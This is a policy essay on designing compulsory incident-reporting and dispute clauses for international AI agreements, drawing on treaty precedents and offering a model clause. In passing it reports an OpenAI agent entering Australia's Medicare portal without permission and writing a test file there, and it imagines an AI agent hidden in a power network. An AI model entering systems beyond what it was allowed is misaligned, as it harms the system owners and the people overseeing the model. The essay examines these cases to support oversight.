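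All these cases concerned nuclear weapons or covert war, and a dispute over a strategic AI system could feel just as threatening. But the governments gave up or narrowed a broad promise to let the ICJ hear almost any legal dispute, and kept many specific promises. In 1987 the United States sued Italy at the ICJ under a friendship treaty, over an American company's factory in Sicily. China rejected the South China Sea award but remains in the law of the sea convention, and Russia appealed against the MH17 decision instead of ignoring it. This record is strong reason not to expect the great powers to submit all AI disputes to a court. They would be less likely to resist a clause limited to incident reports, though a serious enough incident could still make a government want to leave.

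### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

India's dispute with Pakistan is a harder test because the procedure was narrow and technical. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between the two countries and sends disputes to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration. In August 2016 Pakistan started an arbitration over the design of Indian hydroelectric plants. In October India asked for a neutral expert on essentially the same questions, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, paused both processes until 2022. India has never taken part in the arbitration, which it maintains is illegal.

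On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any link. The next day, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The treaty does not allow either government to suspend it alone, and in June the arbitrators hearing a case under it unanimously held that India's decision did not affect their powers. They reasoned that compulsory settlement would lose its value if a state could stop a case by suspending the treaty.

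The arbitrators went further on 31 August 2026. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports that they considered India's public statements because it had filed no pleadings, and found that neither sovereignty, alleged terrorism nor changed circumstances justified the suspension. They also found that the suspension was not a valid countermeasure, partly because it disabled the procedure for settling disputes. They barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. Because India had stopped sharing updates, they also ordered it to tell Pakistan, the expert and the arbitrators about any changes to its construction schedule.

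That last order is the closest recent parallel to ordering an unwilling nuclear power to share AI safety information. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) reports that India's foreign ministry replied that the arbitrators' pronouncements would have "no effect on India's actions" on its projects. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026), written in late September, says the suspension had given India more room to build on the western rivers, though large-scale storage or diversion was still years away. On 20 November, when a Pakistani minister arrived in Delhi for a regional conference, India's foreign ministry said its position had not changed, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026).

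It is less clear whether the neutral expert's process is continuing. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* says that it stopped after India's announcement, but the arbitrators expect his decision in July 2027.

The case shows that arbitrators can rule without the respondent's participation, but it doesn't show that they can get information from the respondent. It also shows that an unrelated dispute can halt a technical procedure, so an AI reporting system between the United States and China might not survive a crisis over Taiwan. But the Indus treaty had operated for 65 years, through several wars, before India suspended it. If India resumed its construction updates or kept the concrete below the ordered levels, the arbitrators would have had more influence than India's statements suggest.

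### What rivals have accepted

During the Cold War, rivals accepted some inspections that the host could not refuse. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, American and Soviet observers could enter each other's stations at any time, and China joined in 1983. The signatories had agreed to keep the continent free of military activity, so the stations held few secrets. In 1986 in Stockholm, 35 states, including both superpowers, agreed that any of them could demand an inspection of military activities in Europe. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The Stockholm agreement was politically binding but was not a treaty.

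The negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles show that changing how inspections work can make them acceptable. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet Union refused, and that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to one production facility, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but thought the check was good enough. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

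An AI equivalent might confirm that a safeguard was running, or that an agent had stopped, without revealing the model or its instructions. The secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart describe could eventually perform such checks. An independent body could also inspect for both sides and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state must trust such a body to be impartial and to keep out spies, which the experience in Iraq makes difficult. If Washington and Beijing rejected even a yes-or-no check on hardware both had examined, fear of exposing secrets could hardly be their main reason.

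Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that changes of leadership or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reported in a 2007 article that about half had a clause on settling disputes. These clauses were more common where members were uncertain about the future, were tempted to break the agreement or might later regret a promise. All three conditions apply to sharing AI safety information, so her findings suggest that governments negotiating a treaty on it would see a use for a dispute clause.

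Koremenos's findings do not show that the United States and China would sign a treaty with compulsory procedures. She studied only concluded treaties, so her sample leaves out negotiations that failed over inspections or courts. A dispute clause may also require only negotiation, as the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention does. That convention is some evidence against the pattern she found, because its drafters faced considerable uncertainty and still left out compulsory arbitration. A few more AI treaties with equally weak clauses would suggest that governments treat AI as an exception.

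### A start among middle powers

Governments that want a compulsory procedure could adopt one among themselves without waiting for the United States and China. The obvious candidates are those whose leaders signed September's call for control of frontier models. They could promise to report incidents to one another, preserve related records and admit a fact-finding commission when any member asked. Few frontier developers are based in their countries, but their hospitals, banks and ministries hold records of what American and Chinese systems did.

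World trade law offers a precedent. In 2020, China and other WTO members set up an interim appeal arrangement without the United States. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because each wanted its own trade rulings to be enforceable.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a less encouraging example. Canada, Norway and other middle powers promoted it without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. The treaty lets a majority of members send a fact-finding mission to a member suspected of a breach. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, having decided after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that they might need mines. A treaty among middle powers can thus establish a procedure and still lose members when the states outside it become more threatening.

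Chatham House doubts that middle powers would get even that far, because they worry more about access to AI than about regulating it. An American threat to withhold chips or models could divide them quickly. The call for control is some evidence that their priorities have changed, but signing it required little of them. If its supporters have not begun negotiating a binding text by the end of 2027, Chatham House's doubt will look justified.

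### Whether compulsion makes people report less

Another objection is that a compulsory procedure could leave governments knowing less, even if they accept it. People who expect punishment may stop recording or looking for mistakes, and a developer that must report incidents when it discovers them has some reason to avoid discovering them.

Aviation provides the best evidence for this concern. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The US aviation regulator started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. It removes identifying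 details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. NASA has received well over a million reports.

But the United States does require airlines to notify accident investigators immediately of every accident and of certain serious incidents, and the protection for pilots does not cover accidents or crimes. Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring air traffic controllers to report their mistakes and protecting those who did from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to several hundred in the first year. The increase suggests that fear of punishment had discouraged reporting more than the legal duty did, although the number of reports does not measure whether flying became safer.

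An AI treaty could copy this division. Developers would have to report a short list of serious incidents, such as an agent entering another country's government systems. Engineers could report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot fine anyone and that shares the lessons without naming the company. This would protect them less than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls might identify the company. Governments are also harder to protect than pilots, since no agency can promise that a rival will not use an admission against them.

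The new reporting laws in Europe and the United States will provide some evidence on whether compulsion discourages developers from finding and disclosing problems. A fall in voluntary reports would suggest that it does, but could also mean that fewer things had gone wrong. Tracking who discovers each serious incident first would be more informative. If victims and journalists were first to discover a growing share of incidents after reporting became compulsory, developers would probably be looking less carefully or disclosing less of what they found.

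## Drafting a compulsory information clause for an AI agreement

Governments that want a compulsory procedure, whether among middle powers or with the United States and China, can borrow much of the wording. They can draw on the binding rules that already require states to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and on the AI treaties that researchers have drafted.

### The nuclear accident convention

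On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident at Chernobyl. By 26 September, states had adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) separates a quick warning from a fuller report. A state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever data it has on eight points, including the cause, the nature of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. An affected country may ask for more information. Every member must keep a contact point open at all times. The duty to notify also covers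 accidents at private companies' facilities, so a claimant does not have to attribute a company's conduct to the state.

An AI clause could copy most of this. The two stages are especially useful because the sender can't postpone the warning until it has finished investigating. OpenAI gave the Australian parliament that reason for its delay.

The convention's trigger is weaker because it applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether this condition is met, and its neighbours may not know about the accident. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reproduces declarations in which Italy and Saudi Arabia called this unsatisfactory and said that members should report every accident. India objected that the convention did not require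 notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but joined because the five nuclear powers had promised to report all accidents.

The article on disputes is too slow for an emergency, because a claimant could wait eighteen months for a tribunal. The two governments must first consult, and only after a year can either take the dispute to arbitration or the ICJ. If they cannot agree within six more months on how to organise the arbitration, either can ask the president of the ICJ or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators.

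The convention lets member states reject both arbitration and the ICJ, and 36 of about 130 have done so. They include the United States, China, France and Russia, the four states with the most reactors. China rejected them on the day it signed, according to the IAEA. Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia accept both procedures. This pattern is discouraging for AI, because the states with the most to report accepted the duty to report but refused to let anyone enforce it.

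### Twenty-four hours under the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, deal better with a state that withholds information. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. If the event may be an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). An annex reduces the room for judgment by setting four criteria: the event has a serious impact, is unusual, may spread abroad, or may lead to limits on travel or trade. The government must notify the WHO if any two are met. It must always report some diseases, such as smallpox.

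The WHO can ask a government to verify press reports or a doctor's message without waiting for an official notice, and the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January 2020. Chinese officials replied with a report of 44 cases on 3 January, about a day later than these rules required.

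More important information took longer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries saw the genome only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. Chinese authorities confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO officials praised China in public while complaining in private about the lack of data, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained. The regulations require a government to keep sending detailed information after its first notice, including laboratory results, but set no fixed deadline for each item.

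The WHO could not send investigators into China without its agreement. Other governments could not take China to arbitration, because the regulations allow this only between states that have both declared that they accept arbitration, and few if any have. An AI clause should therefore set deadlines for the follow-up as well as the first notice. It should also let a body that doesn't need the state's goodwill decide whether the state has failed to comply.

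### Dispute articles in draft AI treaties

The most detailed draft for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on large training runs. Article XI of their draft lets any member raise a concern about another member, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

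If the reply does not settle the matter, the complaining member can go to an Executive Council. The council can have a technical body collect documents. The council can also decide whether there was a violation and respond with anything from extra monitoring to a recommendation of "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes. The procedure does not provide for arbitration or a court.

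The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would approve inspections by consensus. Either could presumably block an inspection of itself, and Australia would have no vote. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 that approved inspections by majority, so no single government could block one. Scher and colleagues attribute the later design to the two countries' power over AI. A halt to training would indeed need both countries' consent at every stage, but an information clause with the same design would let the two governments with the most to disclose decide whether they had disclosed enough.

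Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which government safety institutes would audit the largest models and could have their development paused. They also want companies to report incidents. Their proposal has no article on disputes and leaves enforcement to the member states, so if an American institute passed a model that an Australian one considered dangerous, Australia would have no procedure for disputing the decision. However, their text is a list of recommended provisions, and they may have left a dispute procedure for negotiators to add.

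### Who owes the duty, and what it covers

Drafters must first decide whom to bind. A treaty binds states, but companies usually hold the information, so each member needs a domestic law that makes developers report. If members promise only to pass such a law, a state can comply even when no information arrives. If they promise that the affected country will receive the information, every late report from a company puts its government in breach. In the OSPAR case, Ireland argued that the treaty obliged the United Kingdom to provide the information, not just to set up a domestic system for disclosing it, and the tribunal agreed on that point.

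Governments will resist taking responsibility for every company, so a more realistic compromise is to make each state fully responsible for passing on what its officials know, and for having and enforcing a law that requires companies to report. A state without such a law could not use ignorance as an excuse. The law should cover developers that are based in the country or run their systems there, because an American company's AI agent may operate from a data centre in Norway.

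A compulsory clause is harder to write for armed forces and spy agencies. No government will report its own deliberate espionage, and a clause that demanded this would attract few signatures. But a complete exemption would tempt a government to claim that a company's runaway agent had been working for the army. The nuclear convention makes reporting military weapons accidents voluntary, and Britain declared when it joined that it would in practice report them. An AI clause could also make reporting military incidents voluntary, provided that an independent panel could check the claim that an incident was military.

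Drafters can next divide the information members must share into four classes, each with its own rule. A single duty to provide "relevant information" would have to be loose enough to accommodate the most secret item it covers, which would make it loose for everything else as well.

| Class | What it contains | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | What happened, when, to which systems, and whether the danger continues | Within 48 hours of discovery | The affected country |
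| Safeguards | Which controls should have prevented the incident, whether they were running and what has changed since | Five days after a request | The affected country, without details that would help an attacker |
| Test results | Results and methods of earlier tests, and any assessment of the system's risks | Five days after a request | The affected country in summary, an independent expert in full |
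| Technical detail | Logs, instructions, code and supervised access to the system | When a fact-finding panel asks | The expert; the affected country gets the entries about its own systems |

Incident notices burden the sender least and help the recipient most, so they can have the strictest rule. Test results have to come with the methods used to produce them because, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, small changes to the instructions that testers give a model can greatly alter its score. The phrase "any assessment" is meant to cover internal memos, which a narrow definition could exclude, as the OSPAR Convention's definition excluded the reports that Ireland wanted.

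The incident clause covers test results only for systems that have been involved in an incident. A regular exchange of results for new models would also be valuable, but it would have no incident to trigger it, and governments would have to agree on which models were powerful enough to be covered. They could sign the incident clause first and leave the regular exchange to a separate protocol.

### The trigger and the clock

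A clause that lists the events states must report is safer than one that requires notice of any "serious" or "significant" incident. Outsiders can check whether a listed event happened, such as an AI system entering a foreign government's computers without permission. The broader wording will cover events that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the state with the information decide whether it has to share it, like the words "as appropriate" in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

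A list of reportable incidents can produce too many reports. OpenAI's own search for incidents covered "billions" of test and training runs, according to Information Age, and most of what such searches find will be trivial. The clause should require urgent notice for intrusions into the systems of governments, hospitals, banks and utilities. Lesser incidents can go into a monthly summary.

Some drafters would instead use a technical threshold, usually the amount of computing used to train a model. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand, which suggests that little is known about the right level. Any threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, then after little more than two years a developer could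 match an existing model with a tenth of the computing. A threshold set just below the amount used for the existing model would not cover the new one.

The nuclear convention's amendment procedure would be poorly suited to updating such a number. A majority of members must ask for a conference, two-thirds must adopt the change, and it then binds only those that accept it. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the head of the treaty's agency could change a threshold immediately, but the change would last beyond 30 days only if the council approved it. That is fast enough, though some governments will dislike giving one official so much power. An incident clause can mostly avoid the need for such updates, because an intrusion into a hospital's computer systems does the same damage whatever the size of the AI model.

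The reporting deadline is best counted from the moment the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident happened, which its internal messages will usually show. Counting from the incident itself would put a company in breach if it didn't discover the incident in time, and counting from confirmation would let a company delay its report by investigating slowly. If the developer has 24 hours to tell its government, and the government then has 24 hours to tell the other country, the warning arrives within two days of the developer having those grounds.

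The agreement must also say who settles disagreements about whether the trigger was met. The state that holds the information is an unreliable judge, and a claimant that could decide alone might invent incidents to obtain a rival's secrets. If all members voted, they would side with their allies. A better first step, drawn from the health regulations, is to let a country with evidence ask questions and get a reply by a fixed date. If the two countries still disagree, a small panel of experts can decide, as one did in the Bystroe canal dispute.

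### From questions to a ruling

Almost every treaty requires the two sides to negotiate first, which is sensible because most incidents will be misunderstandings. But if the duty to negotiate has no time limit, a respondent can keep meeting and then argue, as Russia successfully did against Georgia, that the claimant has not really tried to negotiate. The clause should let the claimant move to the next step after a fixed number of days, whether or not the two sides have met.

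Fact-finding should come before arbitration, since arbitrators would have little to decide on without the AI system's logs. The UN watercourses convention lets one state start an inquiry without the other's consent, but only after six months. An AI clause has to shorten that wait to days. The fact-finding panel also needs a short list of factual questions and a way to fill its seats if one side doesn't appoint anyone.

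The nuclear convention allows either the president of the ICJ or the UN Secretary-General to make the appointment, with a rule for cases where each side asks a different one. A single appointing authority is simpler. The Secretary-General is appointed on the Security Council's recommendation, so a claimant against a permanent member might trust the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration more. Members should agree on a standing list of experts in advance, because security checks take longer than a few days and a respondent could otherwise object to each new name until the logs were gone.

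States' willingness to provide material depends partly on who may see it. The nuclear convention lets recipients use the data freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two might insist on this, but it would make other countries reluctant to report. Less is exposed when an expert reads the full record and reports only findings, as in the procedures for secret evidence described earlier.

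Every major power will demand a security exception and will stay out of the agreement without one. But if the exception covers whatever a state "considers" contrary to its security, as the WTO's exception for information does, each state can choose whether to comply with the rest of the clause. A narrower exception would let a state keep secrets from the other government but not from the panel's expert, and would never let it withhold the first warning. The clause need not cover model weights, since a panel can test a model without taking a copy.

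Drafters also have to decide which parts a state may refuse on joining, and the default seems to matter a great deal. UNEP's *Article 11* shows that under the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, arbitration and the ICJ are compulsory only for members that declare they accept them, and only a handful have. The nuclear convention makes both compulsory for every member that does not object, and about 95 states did not. Some of those states may have expected that nobody would sue them, but an opt-out is still clearly better for claimants than an opt-in. The United States and China both rejected arbitration under the nuclear convention, so a clause that allowed no opt-out from arbitration would probably keep both from joining. The clause should therefore let states opt out of arbitration but not of any other part.

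The penalty then has to follow from the panel's own finding that a state withheld information, rather than from an arbitral award, so that it also applies to states that have refused arbitration. Suspending the monthly summaries is a suitable penalty for an ordinary default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft contemplates military strikes against a secret superintelligence project, but a clause about late reports should not include them.

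### A model clause

In plain words, the clause could read:

1. Each member shall by law require developers and civilian agencies that are based or operate on its territory to report a listed incident to its national authority. They shall do so within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that it happened, and shall keep all related records for two years.
2. A listed incident is one in which an AI system, without permission, enters or disrupts a computer system of a government, hospital, bank or utility in another member's territory. Members shall review the list every year and may change it by a two-thirds vote. Each member shall also send the others a monthly summary of all incidents reported to it.
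3. Within 24 hours of learning of a listed incident from any source, the authority shall notify the affected member's contact point, which shall have staff on duty at all times. The notice shall say what happened, when, which systems were involved and whether the danger continues. Missing facts do not justify delay, and a notice is not an admission of fault.
4. A member with evidence of a listed incident may put questions to the member from whose territory it appears to come. That member shall acknowledge them within 24 hours and answer within five days, including on safeguards, earlier tests and any assessment of the system's risks.
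5. If the answer is late or inadequate, the asking member may demand a panel of three from a standing list of experts. Each side shall name one within three days. Within three more days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration shall name the chair and fill any empty seat.
6. The panel shall decide whether a listed incident happened, what caused it and whether the danger continues. Members shall give it the records and access it asks for. It shall report within 30 days.
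7. A member may withhold secret material from another member but shall show it to an expert whom the panel chooses, and who shall report only findings. No member has to hand over model weights. No exception applies to a notice under paragraph 3.
8. If the panel finds that a member has withheld a notice, an answer or access, the other members shall stop sending it monthly summaries after 14 days, unless it complies or three-quarters of them vote against this. They shall continue to send urgent warnings.
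9. Either side may take a remaining dispute to binding arbitration, with an award due within 90 days. A member may opt out of this paragraph on joining, but of no other.
10. A member may leave on one year's notice and remains bound for incidents that happened before it left.

Lawyers would quickly find problems with this clause. The term "AI system" would also cover a criminal's use of an agent to rob a bank. This would add reports, though the bank's government would probably want them. Paragraph 3 leaves out military accidents unless the authority happens to hear of them, and a government could hide them from the authority.

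### The Medicare incident under the clause

Suppose Australia and the United States had both joined before June 2026, and the United States had opted out of arbitration. In the table, each side uses all the time it has.

| Date in 2026 | Under the clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody has to report, because OpenAI does not know | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | The developer's 24 hours begin | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
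| 14 August | The American authority notifies Australia's contact point | Australia does not know |
| 15 August | Australia sends its questions | Australia does not know |
| 20 August | Answers are due | Australia does not know |
| 21 August | If they are inadequate, Australia demands a panel | Australia does not know |
| 27 August | The panel is complete | Australia does not know |
| 10 September | The panel is examining the logs | OpenAI emails a public inbox |
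| 22 September | The panel is drafting its report | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 26 September | The report is due | A government task force is investigating |
| 6 October | Australia has had the report for ten days | OpenAI answers questions in Sydney |

Notice would have come 27 days earlier, which would have been a real gain. Information Age reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, began checking on 14 September whether the flaw was genuine, so it was probably still open then. Anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. OpenAI also said in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. This meant the agent could write to the system as well as read from it, and a panel would have wanted to see what else it wrote. OpenAI said its review had found no sign of lasting access, and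 the panel could have checked that against the logs.

Under the clause, Australia would have learned of the intrusion after 57 days instead of 84. OpenAI itself had not noticed the intrusion for 55 of those 57 days. The Straits Times reports that the company found it only while reviewing old runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. A duty to search for similar cases after a known incident would have changed little, because OpenAI was already searching. An information clause can't replace monitoring, which might have caught the intrusion in June.

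Australia caused part of the remaining delay. In its first email, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian, says that Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI on 22 September. If those dates are right, Australia took twelve days to respond to the offer. It might have seen at least some of the material without a compulsory procedure. The contact point in paragraph 3 might have shortened the wait.

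The example also depends on an American law that does not exist. Until Congress passed such a law, the United States would breach paragraph 1, and Australia would still receive no notice.

### When a major power refuses

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an Australian electricity company finds an AI agent in the network that controls its power lines. The agent's traffic leads to a data centre in China. Both countries have joined the agreement, but China has opted out of arbitration, as it did under the nuclear convention.

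- On 1 March, Australia sends its evidence and asks who runs the agent, whether it is still active and whether other copies exist.
- On 2 March, China acknowledges the questions.
- On 6 March, it answers that no listed incident took place and that the data centre's work concerns national security.
- On 7 March, Australia demands a panel. China names nobody.
- On 13 March, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration completes the panel without China's help. China refuses it access.
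- On 12 April, the panel reports.
- On 26 April, the other members stop sending China their monthly summaries, unless three-quarters of them have voted against it.

Australia would have a finding after six weeks, whereas the civil aviation council took 38 months over flight MH17. The panel could use records from the electricity company and from the networks in other member countries that had carried the traffic. It could probably establish that an agent had entered, when it entered and which controls it reached. It might also learn from other members' reports that the same agent had appeared elsewhere, and those members' power companies could then look for it.

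The panel could not say with confidence who had instructed the agent, whether the intrusion was an accident, or whether a copy of the agent remained in the network. These are the answers Australia most needs, and the evidence for them is in the data centre. The panel could draw an inference against China from its refusal, but that would not help engineers find hidden code.

The suspension would not change China's mind if the agent was a military tool, because revealing how the tool works would harm China far more than losing other countries' incident summaries. If a private developer had lost control of the agent, China would have more reason to cooperate, because the same agent might be loose in Chinese networks. It could show the logs to the panel's expert without giving them to Australia. A refusal would therefore suggest that an accident was somewhat less likely, though a government may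 also protect a careless company out of embarrassment.

If China had accepted arbitration, an award confirming the breach and ordering disclosure could have followed by 11 July. China could have called the award void, as it did with the South China Sea award. China could also announce that it was leaving the agreement. It would still be bound for this incident, but that obligation would not secure access to the data centre.

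States are more likely to refuse during the negotiations than after an incident. The panel would be compulsory for every member, a feature China already disliked in the watercourses convention. The United States might object just as strongly to foreign experts reading an American company's logs. If negotiators have to make concessions, they should give up arbitration first, since the states that matter most would probably opt out of it anyway. They could next give up the panel's right to enter a developer's premises, because a panel can still work from the victim's records. They should keep the fixed dates for notice and answers, even if they have to give up everything else. The health regulations had little more than that in January 2020, and China replied to a request under them in two days, though the reply did not include the genome.
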